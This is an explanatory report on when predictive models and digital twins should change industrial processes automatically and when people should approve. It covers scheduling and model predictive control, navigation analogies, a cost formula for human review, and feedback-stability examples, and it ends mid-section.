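# When predictive models should change industrial processes automatically and when people should decide

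## How a prediction becomes a change in the plant

Predictive models of industrial processes are computer programs that use measurements from a factory, refinery or power station to calculate what the process will do next, such as when a machine will fail, how late an order will finish, or how much energy a furnace will waste overnight. In many plants, the forecast appears on a screen and a person decides whether to change anything. The forecast can also go straight to the equipment and change a temperature, a flow or a production schedule without anyone approving it first, which is called a closed loop. Whether a decision belongs in a closed loop depends mostly on how much harm a bad change would do and how soon the next measurement would show the mistake.

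### One reading, once round the loop

In this example, which uses invented figures, a chemical reactor should stay near 80 °C. A sensor in the vessel produces a small voltage, and a transmitter converts it into a time-stamped reading of 82 °C. This reading, and later the command sent back to the reactor, travel through hardware and software that engineers call operational technology.

One temperature is a thin description of a reactor. The concentration of product inside the vessel matters more, and often only a laboratory can measure it, some time afterwards. So the software has to estimate what the sensors do not show. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, describe the plant with equations that, in simplified form, come down to two:

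x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), p)

y(k) = h(x(k))

The state x holds everything about the plant that affects its future, such as temperatures and concentrations. The inputs u are the settings that a person or a controller can change, such as valve positions. The parameters p are constants such as reaction rates, y holds the sensor readings, and k counts time steps. An estimator uses the first equation to move its last estimate of x forward one step and the second to predict the sensor readings. It then corrects the estimate based on the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

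The forecast comes from running the first equation forward many steps. Suppose it gives 88 °C in ten minutes if the cooling valve stays where it is. An optimiser repeats the forecast for other valve movements, discards those that break a limit, and picks the cheapest of the rest. Repeating this search at every time step is called model predictive control. The choice then becomes a command, usually a new setpoint, which is the target value for a simpler controller. That controller drives the actuator, here a motor on the cooling valve. More water flows, and some minutes later the sensor reads 81 °C where the model had forecast 80. Part of that one-degree gap is noise and part is model mismatch, the difference between the plant's modelled and actual responses. The gap goes into the next estimate, and the loop starts again.

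Nearly all of this process works the same way whether or not a person is involved in the decision. A person who is involved steps in between the choice of an action and the command to carry it out. If the automatic link between those two steps is removed, the software still measures, estimates and forecasts, but the valve doesn't move until someone moves it.

The weak point is f. Engineers can derive it from conservation of mass and energy. Himmel and colleagues say such models hold up over a wide range of operating conditions but require a lot of expertise and upkeep. Engineers can also fit f to plant records with machine learning, which takes less work and is easy to repeat after a change. But old records may no longer match the plant because pipes have fouled, equipment has aged or someone has modified the design, and collecting fresh data can mean stopping production. Hybrid models combine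 the two approaches and extrapolate better than models fitted to data alone. In batch production, some measurements arrive only after the batch is over, so any correction based on them has to wait for the next batch.

### Digital model, digital shadow, digital twin

A common academic classification sorts these systems by the direction in which data move automatically. A digital model has no live connection to the plant. An engineer builds it by hand, and it doesn't show later changes to the production line unless someone updates it. A digital shadow updates itself from plant data, but people interpret its results and act on them. A digital twin can also send instructions back to the plant, so it "closes the control loop", as Ellwein, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) summarise the distinction in *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model*. For instance, a simulation forecasts a delay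 and the production process reconfigures itself. Reconfiguration here means changing the route, schedule, machine assignment or setpoints within the existing plant.

The official definitions are looser, and a system that only monitors can meet them. ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2023), an international vocabulary standard, requires "data connections that enable convergence between the physical and digital states" at an appropriate rate, but not automatic action. Its introduction lists purposes such as simulation and visualisation, and includes external management of the physical thing only where necessary. The manufacturing standard, ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021), lists both real-time control and off-line analytics among a twin's applications.

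Researchers are no more consistent in how they use the term "digital twin". *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, found no agreed definition and treats control of the real object through its twin as an optional addition to monitoring. According to *Towards the Human Digital Twin* (2024), some authors apply the term to systems with no two-way exchange of data. So a company's announcement that it runs a digital twin tells a reader very little about who acts on the forecasts. The strict sense is the useful one for that question, so from here on "digital twin" means a model that is kept current with plant data and whose results change the plant automatically.

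### Who has to say yes

Several arrangements fall between a shadow and a strict twin, and people often call them all "a human in the loop". In advisory mode, the software recommends a change, and a person carries it out or rejects it. In approval mode, the software can make the change itself, but only after a person agrees. In supervision mode, the software acts at once, while a person watches and can override it.

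If the person is busy and doesn't respond, a system that requires approval leaves the plant unchanged, while a supervised system makes the change anyway. An approval system fits the strict definition of a twin poorly. It has a channel back to the plant, which is enough for the data-flow classification, but no change reaches the plant until someone approves it.

In *APEX*, Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), who write for the German company Qunevo, describe how approval might work in production scheduling. The return path, from the plan back to the plant, is a proposal they have not built. Progress reports, machine availability and material changes update the planning model. Software computes a candidate plan, and an authorised planner releases one specific version of it. Before the plan goes to the system that governs production, the software checks that the plant is still in the state the plan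 was based on. That last check is easy to leave out but probably matters a good deal, because the plant can change while the plan awaits approval. Grumbach and Görlitz cite a factory where the planning system took in new data once a day while conditions changed within the day, and employees repeatedly overrode its plans.

They also separate approving a plan from approving the rules that generate plans. In their test on a small synthetic factory, the original plan finished all jobs in 80 minutes at a production cost of 30 units. When the request put cost first and finishing time second, the cost fell to 12 units and the finishing time rose to 150 minutes. Each plan is correct under its own objective, so a planner who sees only finished schedules could approve dozens of them without noticing that somebody had changed the objective.

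### Plant decisions by time scale

The loop above applies to both the reactor's cooling valve and a factory's production schedule, but it repeats in seconds for the valve and in hours for the schedule. Engineers therefore arrange plant decisions in layers by speed, and each layer sets targets for the faster one below it. The times in this table are typical.

| Layer | Time scale | What changes | What a wrong decision costs |
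|---|---|---|---|
| Protective systems | Up to seconds | A valve shuts, a machine stops | A missed shutdown can injure people or wreck equipment; a needless one halts production |
| Basic control | Seconds | Valve positions, motor speeds | Usually a little off-target product or extra wear, if the next reading corrects it |
| Supervisory optimisation | Minutes | Setpoints | Wasted energy or a run of poor product |
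| Scheduling | Hours | Order, route and machine for each job | Late orders, needless set-ups, idle staff |
| Layout and supply | Weeks to months | Equipment, suppliers, staffing | Capital, contracts and jobs that are hard to restore |

The boundaries between layers vary. Himmel and colleagues describe a layer that sets economically optimal targets over hours to days, and regulatory control that works within seconds. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), has four tiers and starts lower, with the sensors and valves.

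The safety instrumented system in the top row of the table is a separate protective system that brings the plant to a safe state whatever the other controllers do. It has to act automatically because people are too slow, even though its errors can have the worst consequences in the table. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to leave a decision to people.

For the other rows, the important difference is the number of chances to correct. A basic controller that runs once a second makes 28,800 corrections in an eight-hour shift, and a scheduler that runs every hour makes eight. The decision to build a new production hall allows none. It is a restructuring, meaning a lasting change to layout, equipment, suppliers, staffing or the process itself, and its result may take months to show up in the data. A disruption, meaning a sudden change that makes past data a poor guide, can make forecasts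 less accurate at any layer, but the slow layers provide the fewest readings for detecting it.

Errors also pass down from the supervisory layer. If it sends a bad setpoint, a well-tuned basic controller will hold the process precisely at that value, so good control at the lower level is not evidence that the setpoint was right.

Plants are less automated than the diagram suggests. *Supervisory control*, an undated set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes real-time optimisation, the automatic calculation of the most profitable setpoints, as rare in industry. Model predictive control is established in refining and petrochemicals but less common elsewhere than engineers expected around 1990, and manual control is still common. Many plants therefore still have to decide whether to connect a model to the middle layers at all.

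### A machine that will be 90 minutes late

An invented case from the scheduling layer illustrates these terms. A batch is scheduled to start on machine A at 10:00 and run for two hours. At 10:00 it turns out that A will not be ready until 11:30, so the batch will finish at 13:30, 90 minutes late. Machine B is idle. Moving the batch there would add 30 minutes of set-up and 20 minutes of slower running, so it would finish at 12:50. The move saves 90 − 50 = 40 minutes.

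With a digital model, someone has to run each forecast by hand. An operator phones the planner, who types the outage into a simulation, compares the two routes and calls the shift leader. If that takes 25 minutes, the set-up starts at 10:25 and the saving shrinks to 15 minutes. The planner may also be using an old figure for B's speed.

With a digital shadow, plant data have already updated the model, so both finishing times are on the planner's screen at 10:00. In advisory mode, the planner still decides and reassigns the batch. If that takes five minutes, 35 of the 40 minutes remain. In approval mode, the planner would press a button and the software would reassign the batch.

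With a digital twin, the software reassigns the batch at 10:00 and the factory loses none of the 40 minutes. Only the decision is automatic, so a fitter still has to set up machine B by hand. If a planner is supervising, cancelling in the first minute wastes almost no work, but it wastes more once the fitter has taken B's old tooling apart.

Each minute the planner spends deciding makes the change a minute late here, but only because the forecast came at the last moment. If it had come at 9:30, the planner could have taken half an hour to decide and still made the change on time, so early forecasts weaken the case for automatic action.

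The sum also simplifies real schedules by assuming that B has nothing else to do and that one late machine delays everything. In Grumbach and Görlitz's synthetic factory, taking one machine out for the first hour lengthened the whole plan by only 15 minutes.

The forecast may also be wrong. If A's true delay is D minutes, the move saves D − 50, so it loses 20 minutes if the repair takes only 30. Suppose the fault is either a jammed part (30 minutes) or a failed bearing (150 minutes), with even odds. The average delay is still 90 and the average saving from moving at once is still 40, but half the time the move does harm. If a technician first spends w minutes opening the machine to identify the fault, the factory saves 100 − w when the bearing has failed and loses nothing when a part has jammed. The average saving is then 50 − w/2, so inspecting first is better than moving at once if it takes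 less than 20 minutes. The advantage comes from knowing which fault it is, so a vibration sensor that could tell a bad bearing from a jam would give the software the same information without the wait.

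## What car navigation shows about delays, restructuring and disruption

Moving a late batch from machine A to machine B is like leaving a blocked motorway at the next exit. Engineers have compared factories with maps and navigation systems since at least 2008, often to argue that a plant should re-plan as readily as a car's navigation system does. The comparison suits some plant decisions well and others badly, and only some of the reasons it fails are reasons to involve a person.

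### From a new route to a new machine

A navigation system stores the road network as junctions and the stretches of road between them. Each stretch has a travel time, which the service keeps updating from current traffic speeds. The software adds up the times along possible routes from the start to the destination and picks the fastest. Suppose the usual route takes 25 minutes, an accident raises that to 45, and a detour takes 32. The device suggests the detour, which saves 13 minutes, and the driver decides whether to take it. Either way, the device recalculates from the car's new position.

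Each step has a counterpart in production:

| On the road | In the factory |
|---|---|
| Map of junctions and roads | List of machines, the steps each can perform, and the transport between them |
| Live travel times | Machine states, queues, set-up times and processing times |
| Shortest route | Fastest or cheapest path through the machines still available |
| Proposed turn | Proposed change of machine or sequence |
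| Driver turns or drives on | A person approves or rejects, or the software sends the command at once |
| New position, new calculation | New plant data, new calculation |

*Dynamic Rerouting of Cyber-Physical Production Systems in Response to Disruptions*, by Qamsane, Balta and colleagues, details the right-hand column. One example is a line of ten machines in four groups, with a conveyor running past all of them. When a machine fails, the software removes it from the layout and searches for the remaining routes, including ones nobody defined in advance. A second program ranks the routes by cost, throughput or quality, and a simulation predicts the effects of the change. Although the design has everything a closed loop needs, it sends the result to an operator as a recommendation. The operator decides, like a driver using car navigation, and the plant changes only after the operator approves.

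### With a driver and without one

Writers have used the car comparison both to argue for keeping the driver and to describe systems that do without one. *TomTom for Business Process Management (TomTom4BPM)*, a short 2009 paper by the Dutch computer scientist Van der Aalst, compares car navigation with the software that companies use to move work, such as an insurance claim, from desk to desk. He complained that the software's maps of the work were often missing, wrong or out of date, and that where the software did follow a map, it forced employees to do the same. In a car, by contrast, "the driver is always in control". He wanted office software to work in what this report calls advisory mode, constantly recalculating, showing an expected finishing time and giving directions that people could decline.

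In *Using Process Mining to Generate Accurate and Interactive Business Process Maps*, van der Aalst tested a forecast of when cases would finish, using 1,882 objections to property valuations and property tax that a municipality had handled. Process mining means reconstructing a process from time-stamped records of what happened. He built the forecast from 982 of the cases and tested it on the other 900. It missed the true remaining time by 17 days on average, in a process that took 107 days on average and sometimes more than 200. Always guessing half the average duration missed by 62 days, but that is a weak comparison because it gives the same answer on a case's first day and its last. The forecast is accurate enough to tell a homeowner roughly when to expect an answer, but it would be a poor basis for automatically reassigning a case that seems likely to finish three days late.

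Eight years later the Fraunhofer Institute for Production Technology (IPT) in Aachen used the comparison for a system in which no person fills the driver's role. According to Fraunhofer's release, *New software for increasingly flexible factory processes* (2017), the software stores the steps that each workpiece needs but leaves open which machine will perform them. When a step is due, the software picks a suitable machine that is free, or the one that will be free soonest. If a machine fails, the part goes to another. For instance, a five-axis milling machine can do the work of a simpler three-axis one. *Flexible manufacturing on the road to production runs of one* (2017), from Hannover Messe, the trade fair where the institute planned to show the system, says the part "is simply rerouted".

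Both texts appeared before the demonstration, which was planned for a small production line, so they show what the engineers intended, not how well it worked. According to a later text from Fraunhofer IPT, a product can find its own way through the stations only if all machines, sensors, simulation tools and databases are fully networked. This would be hard to achieve in a factory with thirty-year-old lathes.

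*A GPS for Production Industry*, from Fraunhofer IPK, a sister institute in Berlin, uses the same image for something much closer to van der Aalst's idea, which is giving workers simple, adapted instructions for complicated processes. The comparison with car navigation explains re-planning, but it can't settle whether a model should act or advise, because people who favour either arrangement can use it.

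### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with car navigation works best for plant decisions that, like choosing a turn, are frequent, local, low-stakes and reversible. Frequent choices produce enough results to show how often the software is wrong. A local mistake affects one car or one workpiece. When the stakes are low and the choice is reversible, a driver who takes a wrong turn loses a few minutes and leaves at the next exit. Choosing between two similar milling machines for a workpiece on a pallet is about the closest factory equivalent to choosing a turn at a junction.

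"Local" is the easiest property to get wrong. Suppose the five-axis machine is free at 10:00 and the software gives it a two-hour job that a three-axis machine could have done. This is the fastest choice for that part, but at 10:15 another part arrives that only the five-axis machine can handle, and it waits 105 minutes. An experienced dispatcher who knew about the 10:15 arrival would have kept the machine free, and so would software that had the schedule. The mistake was leaving the schedule out of the calculation, so handing the decision to a person fixes it only if that person has information that the software lacks.

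### Batches that cannot turn back

A driver who takes the wrong road can turn back and lose a few minutes, but a batch that has reacted for an hour at the wrong temperature may be scrap. Many processes have such a point of no return. Moving a batch to another vessel takes a phone call or a line of code before the raw materials go in, and may be impossible afterwards. Software could therefore be allowed to move batches freely until filling starts, and after that either need a person's agreement or be barred from moving them.

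Restructuring is even harder to fit into the comparison. A navigation system chooses among existing roads, so it cannot propose building a bypass. A planning authority makes that decision. It may well use the same traffic data, but it takes years and has to live with the result. A factory that uses its scheduling model to decide on a new production hall is in much the same position as the planning authority.

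### When the map is wrong

Valckenaers, Saint Germain and colleagues (2008), in *Intelligent Product = Intelligent Agent + Intelligent Being*, used maps as a pattern for factory software before either van der Aalst or Fraunhofer IPT made the comparison. They argued that maps work well partly because roads and coastlines change slowly, and partly because small errors do little harm when a person with basic map-reading skills makes the decisions and can look at the road if two maps disagree.

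A factory changes faster than a coastline, but Valckenaers and colleagues think live tracking can keep a model of it sound through moderate change. The tracking has to record the right things, though. Qamsane and colleagues list a machine state called bypass, in which a faulty machine lets parts pass through without working on them. A model that recorded only the movement of parts would show this machine as healthy and keep sending it work. Fraunhofer IPK's *Manufacturing Systems and Production Control* describes a partial safeguard in which a station can reject a job if its own data indicate that it needs maintenance.

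Van der Aalst writes that early navigation systems were of limited use because their maps were coarse and often outdated, and he considers many companies' process models similar. Drivers coped because they could see when the map was wrong, such as when it left out a river ahead. A closed loop has only its sensors, so it will keep acting on any error in its model that they can't detect.

This is an argument for involving people mainly when they have information the model lacks. Drivers have an advantage because they can see things through the windscreen that the device can't detect. An operator standing beside the machine has a similar advantage, but a planner two buildings away, who approves changes on a screen fed by the same model, mostly does not.

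### When everyone gets the same advice

A navigation device calculates the best route for one car. If thousands of cars get the same route, it stops being the best one. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated a mix of drivers with and without routing apps. As app use grew, more traffic moved onto the arterial roads, until the alternative routes took equally long at about 17% use. At that point, no driver can save time by switching routes, but the total delay can still be higher than necessary.

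The most detailed evidence on crowding comes from Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings. They raised the share of cars following a service from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly. In heavy traffic, the cars used fewer stretches of road in total when all of them followed a service than when none did. The reduction was 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome.

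In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19 to 22% even when every car used them. In Rome, the share of cars at which emissions were lowest ranged from 20 to 70%, depending on the service. At higher shares, four of the six services raised emissions 0.5 to 9.1% above the level without navigation. Cornacchia and colleagues plausibly suggest that the cities differed because the recommended roads had been lightly used in Milan but were already busy in Rome. TomTom's eco-routing followed the same pattern as the other services, so giving each car a greener objective didn't solve the problem.

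The researchers also repeated the experiment on an artificial grid of streets, which is probably the most useful part for a factory. With a single stream of cars, the range of routes narrowed as more drivers followed advice, but emissions kept falling. When a second stream crossed the first, the gains levelled off because both streams needed the same junctions. In a plant, the equivalent would be a crane, an oven or a test bench that many routes share.

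These simulations used typical travel times for the hour rather than live ones, so the advice did not change in response to the jams it caused, which is why Cornacchia and colleagues expect the real effect to be larger. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) mathematically model apps that do respond to traffic, updating each driver's route at the next junction. In their model, traffic can swing indefinitely between two parallel highways. One fills up, the apps send drivers to the other, and that one fills up in turn.

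Whether traffic settles depends on how sharply the advice changes and how obediently drivers follow it. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, derive a condition for parallel routes between one origin and one destination:

ℓ < 2μ / (λ·η)

Here ℓ is the steepest rate at which the displayed information changes as a road fills, and μ is the slowest rate at which a road's outflow rises with the number of cars on it. The flow of arriving cars is λ, and η measures how strongly drivers respond to the information. If there is an uncongested balance between the routes and the inequality holds, that balance is the only one, and traffic near it returns to it. Traffic may also settle when the inequality fails. Doubling η halves the largest ℓ that the inequality allows. If η is zero, drivers ignore the information and spread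 out evenly. As η grows without limit, they all take whichever route looks fastest, and the inequality no longer guarantees that traffic settles.

A factory that carries out every proposal automatically is close to that extreme, because it has no equivalent of the stubborn or inattentive drivers who keep some of the traffic on the road spread out.

### Six jobs and one free machine

In this invented case, a machine has just stopped and will be back in an hour. Six jobs are waiting for it, and each needs 30 minutes. A second machine is free. The software works out the best route for each job separately, so it recommends the free machine for all six and forecasts that each will finish in 30 minutes. If all six move, they finish after 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 minutes, and five of the six forecasts are wrong.

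Moving was still better than staying put, because if all six jobs had waited, the last would have finished after 240 minutes. The best plan is for four jobs to move and two to wait, which finishes all six in 120 minutes.

The highway swing can easily happen here too. After an hour, the first machine is running again with an empty queue, while four jobs are left at the second. If the software again handles each job separately, it sends all four back. Someone then carries four workpieces across the hall, and the last job still finishes after 180 minutes.

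Having a person approve each move doesn't help much. Each of the six original proposals is correct if the other five jobs stay where they are, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time has no reason to refuse any. Each calculation needs to include the other proposed moves.

One way to do this is for cars to book their routes. Weyns, Holvoet and Helleboogh (2007) proposed this for road traffic in *Anticipatory Vehicle Routing using Delegate Multi-Agent Systems*, after years of work on factory control and automatic transport vehicles. Each car's software queries the stretches of road ahead for the travel time at its expected arrival, picks a route and reserves it. Other cars' forecasts then include the reservation, which lapses unless the car keeps renewing it. A car changes its route only if the alternative is better by a set margin.

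With booking, the last of the six jobs finish after 120 minutes, the best possible result, without central planning. The first job reserves the free machine until minute 30, and the second reserves it until minute 60. The third could finish at minute 90 on either machine, and from there the jobs use both machines.

Weyns and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of a congested crossroads near Brussels, with 500 vehicles. Drivers who cared only about distance queued on the motorway, while those who cared only about avoiding queues took long detours that used up the time they saved. Trips took the least time when drivers gave distance and queues equal weight. The test varied drivers' priorities but used the booking system throughout, so it is weak evidence that booking itself helps.

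Bookings are useful only if jobs mostly keep them. Valckenaers and colleagues make this point about forecasts in general, which they say should rest on the firm commitments of the other decision-makers. If every job drops its reservation to gain one minute, all the other forecasts go stale, but if jobs never drop their reservations, the plant can't react to a breakdown. The minimum gain that justifies switching has to lie between these extremes, and nobody can set it well without testing it.

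Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose slowing travellers' reactions as another remedy, for example by having the apps update their suggestions less often. Another option is to assign an automated fleet's vehicles to routes partly at random. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) reports advantages from this in simulations that include two equivalent roads with stop signs.

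Unlike a navigation service, a factory's scheduler can also assign all six jobs together, and in a closed loop they will go where it sends them. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services optimise each trip separately because they can't make drivers comply, which rules out the best plan for the whole city. Automatic action therefore makes crowding worse if the software plans each job separately, but easier to fix if it plans them together.

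### When approval is worth its cost

For a single proposal, the choice between acting and asking first comes down to a short sum. Let p be the chance that the proposal is wrong, L the loss if the plant carries out a wrong one, and B the benefit of carrying out a good one. A reviewer catches a share q of the wrong proposals but also rejects a share f of the good ones. Review costs c, including the cost of waiting for it. If a rejected proposal leaves the plant as it was, with no gain and no loss, the average results are:

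Acting automatically: (1 − p)·B − p·L

Asking first: (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − q)·L − c

Subtracting one from the other shows that approval pays when

p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side is what the reviewer costs, in time and in good proposals turned down. The following figures are invented:

| | Short delay | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|
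| Chance that the proposal is wrong, p | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Share of errors caught, q | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from an error, L | €2,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Cost of review and waiting, c | €150 | €20,000 |
| Share of good proposals rejected, f | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Benefit of a good proposal, B | €1,000 | €500,000 |
| Loss prevented, p·q·L | €60 | €240,000 |
| Cost of asking, c + (1 − p)·f·B | €245 | €60,000 |
| Better choice | Act automatically | Ask first |

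For the delay, asking first wastes €185 each time, or €7,400 a week at a plant with 40 such delays. A better reviewer wouldn't change the answer, because even one who never made a mistake would prevent only €100 of losses per proposal, and the review costs €150. For the restructuring, even a poor reviewer is good enough, because with the other figures unchanged, review pays for itself once the reviewer catches more than 15% of the errors. Without review, the restructuring model's proposals are worth nothing on average, because the gains from the good ones and the losses from the bad ones are both €400,000.

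That is some comfort, because p and q are hard to know. The value of q here is a guess, which experiments with real reviewers can replace. For p, it is enough to know which side of a threshold it lies on:

p* = (c + f·B) / (q·L + f·B)

This gives 250/1,300, or about 19%, for the delay and 70,000/1,250,000, or 5.6%, for the restructuring. A scheduling model can therefore be wrong nearly one time in five before anyone should have to approve its proposals. A restructuring model would have to be right about 94% of the time to go without review, and very few companies restructure often enough to find out whether theirs is.

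The calculation uses averages, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that one wrong delay proposal in a hundred costs €1 million and the others still cost €2,000 each. The average loss L rises to €11,980, the reviewer now prevents an average of €359 in losses per proposal, and asking first becomes the better choice. A fixed limit in the control software might still be a better remedy than a reviewer, partly because it doesn't get tired. If it can rule out the million-euro case, acting automatically is the better choice again.

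The formula also omits two factors. A good reviewer may improve a proposal rather than just accept or reject it, which makes review worth more than the calculated value. In a restructuring, employment law may give people a say regardless of the figures.

### When the past stops being a guide

A disruption can change whether a model should act automatically, even when the decision itself stays the same. Swapping two machines is as cheap and reversible in a crisis as in an ordinary week, but the forecast behind the swap may be much worse. If p for the delay rises from 0.05 to 0.3, the reviewer prevents €360 of losses at a cost of €220, so asking first becomes the better choice.

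The argument that disruptions call for human judgement became familiar during the pandemic, when forecasts built on normal demand failed. A model fitted to past records works as long as the process keeps behaving as it did, and more records of ordinary weeks don't prepare it for a week unlike any of them. Software that learns by trial and error can adjust, but usually too slowly to help in a crisis. Reusing what a model learned elsewhere works only if the two settings are similar enough. People can draw on information that never entered the records, such as a news report about a closed border or a supplier's tone of voice on the phone. On this argument, people should be able to overrule the model but should keep its data and what-if calculations in front of them, because they need those in a crisis too.

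This is a good reason to expect p to rise, but it is based on how such models are built, not on a comparison of people and models facing the same crisis. It also applies mainly to models fitted to records. A reactor model derived from the conservation of mass and energy is just as accurate when a supplier goes bankrupt, even if the production schedule has become useless. A disruption may therefore be a reason for people to take over scheduling while the software continues to control the cooling valve.

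Reviewers are in a new situation too, and their sense of what a sensible proposal looks like also comes from ordinary weeks, so q may fall as p rises. Suppose it drops from 0.6 to 0.3 in the delay case. At p = 0.3, the reviewer now prevents only €180 of losses at the same cost of €220, so acting automatically is better again, though only just worth doing. Once p passes one in three, automatic action and review both lose money on average, and the best course is to ignore the proposals. With this weaker reviewer, asking first is not the best of the three options at any value of p.

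That result depends on the invented figures, but it shows that "human judgement" can mean two different things. A person can approve or reject a failing model's proposals, which still limits the choice to the model's list, or can set the list aside and plan afresh. The argument about context and common sense supports the second approach, which takes longer and requires people who can still make a schedule by hand.

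Also, nobody knows p at the start of a disruption, because last year's error rate may no longer apply. Recent results help where decisions are frequent. If the true rate were still 5%, three or more of ten proposals would be wrong only about 1% of the time, so three failures in a morning are a strong sign that something has changed. But by then three errors have already affected the plant, and some errors take longer than a morning to show. It seems better to switch to human approval on an outside signal, such as readings beyond the range of the model's data or news that a port has closed, and to switch back once the forecasts have proved accurate again. Restructuring decisions are too rare for such a count, which is one more reason for people to review them all.

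Some emergencies leave too little time for human review. In the delay case with p = 0.3 and the better reviewer, asking first is worthwhile only if review and waiting together cost less than €290. If each minute of waiting costs €50, there are less than six minutes to find the reviewer and get a decision. For a runaway reaction the limit may be seconds, which is too short for even a good reviewer to help. In such cases, engineers have to decide in advance what the plant will do if the model is unreliable and nobody answers.

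## Control theory on when automatic correction steadies or upsets a process

A rule that fixes in advance how a plant responds to its own measurements is a form of feedback. Control theory provides the mathematics for working out whether such a rule steadies a process or makes it swing. The result depends mainly on how large a correction the rule makes and how old its data are, so the same mathematics applies whether a computer or a planner with a spreadsheet follows the rule.

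### Correcting with old data

Suppose that an invented warehouse holds x units more of a part than it should. Each period, the next delivery changes by K times the deviation, where K is the gain. If nothing else disturbs the stock,

x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k) = (1 − K)·x(k)

With a gain K of 1.2, the rule overcorrects, so a surplus of 100 becomes a shortage of 20, then a surplus of 4, then a shortage of 0.8. Each deviation is 1 − K times the last, which here is −0.2. Deviations shrink whenever 1 − K lies between −1 and 1, so they shrink for any gain above 0 and below 2.

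Now let the stock figures arrive one period late:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k−1)

If the stock has been 100 units too high for two periods, a gain of 1.2 produces successive surpluses of 100, −20, −140, −116, 52 and 191, and the swings keep growing. By the second correction, the warehouse is already 20 units short, but the latest figure still shows a surplus of 100, so the rule removes another 120.

Assuming that each deviation is z times the last gives z² − z + K = 0, which determines the limit on the gain. For gains up to 1/4, both values of z lie between 0 and 1, and the stock returns without swinging. Above 1/4, the values are complex conjugates, so the stock swings. Their product is K, so each has size √K, and the swings die out only if K is below 1. At 1 they continue at the same size, and at 1.2 they grow by about 10% per period. The same method gives a limit of about 0.62 for a delay of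 two periods and 0.28 for five.

Human approval also delays a correction. If the software calculates a correction and a planner approves it one period later, a gain that was harmless when the software applied corrections automatically can make the stock swing out of control. This is another reason for the last-minute check on the plant's state that Grumbach and Görlitz propose.

A model can often remove the problem without faster data. The late figure shows a surplus of 100, but the software has since removed 120, according to its own log, so the stock must now be about 20 short. Correcting by 1.2 times this estimate brings back the harmless series 100, −20, 4. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because at this gain the stock settles as long as the true effect of a correction is between a third and 1.83 times the modelled effect. If the true effect is twice the modelled one, the swings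 grow again.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control, which set the cooling valve in the reactor example, replaces the fixed gain with a search over whole plans. The plan it picks covers the next N steps and has the lowest total cost J, usually something like

J = sum over N steps of [ Q·(y − r)² + R·u² + S·(Δu)² ] + V

Here y is the forecast output, r its target, u the input and Δu the change in the input since the previous step. The weights Q, R and S set the price of missing the target, of using the input at all and of changing it abruptly. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Damping IBR-Induced SSOs* (2026), which concerns unwanted oscillations in power grids, uses the same three weights. The last term, V, puts a price on the state in which the plan leaves the plant. The plan also has to satisfy

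x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

−d ≤ Δu ≤ d

y ≤ y_max + ε, with ε ≥ 0

The first line is the model of the plant. The second keeps the valve between shut and fully open, and the third limits how far it moves in one step. The fourth is a soft limit, which the plan may exceed by ε, but doing so adds a large penalty to J. The textbook *MPC book 2nd edition 3rd printing* explains why engineers treat inputs and outputs differently. Limits on inputs are usually physical, but a disturbance can make a limit on an output impossible to meet, and if that limit were hard, the search would have no solution.

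*A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) describes the method as simulation in reverse. An engineer specifies the result the plant should reach, and the software calculates a sequence of inputs to reach it. The software applies only the first input, then takes new readings and solves the problem again at the next step. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that, in home heating and cooling, this repetition is how the method handles disturbances and model errors.

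Suppose the warehouse has no delay and the controller minimises the sum of the squared deviations and squared corrections over two periods. From a surplus of 100 units, it plans to remove 60 and then 20, which would leave 40 and then 20. It orders only the first removal before making a new plan. If a customer then returns 10 units, the surplus is 50, and the new plan starts by removing 30 units instead of the 20 originally planned. If a lorry could carry only 50 units, the first plan would have been to remove 50 and then 25.

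The engineer Rudolf Kalman pointed out in 1960 that a series of optimal plans can still destabilise a plant. *MPC book 2nd edition 3rd printing* gives the example of a plant that is stable when left alone but whose output at first moves the wrong way after a change. A controller that looks five steps ahead makes deviations grow by 31% per step. With seven steps they shrink by about 1% per step, and with an unlimited horizon by about a third. Engineers therefore lengthen the horizon or choose V to account for everything beyond it. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), careful choices make the controller behave much like one with an infinite horizon.

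A reviewer who approved these plans one at a time would probably miss the fault, as with the six jobs and one free machine, because it only appears in the series of first moves. Engineers should look for it when they design and test the controller.

### The best setpoint according to a wrong model

Real-time optimisation works one layer higher and chooses the setpoints. It uses a steady-state model, which describes where the plant will settle after a change but not how it gets there. In the traditional two-step version, the software waits until the plant has settled, adjusts the model's parameters to fit the readings, calculates the most profitable setpoints and sends them to the controllers below.

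Adjusting a model's parameters may not be enough to find the best setpoint. Suppose that a plant's profit at setpoint u is 20u − u², which peaks at 100 when u is 10. The software models profit as c + 24u − 2u² and can adjust only c. After each adjustment, the model exactly matches the profit measured at the current setpoint. But the model's peak is at 6 whatever the value of c, so the plant stays at 6 and earns 84, even after more measurements at that setpoint.

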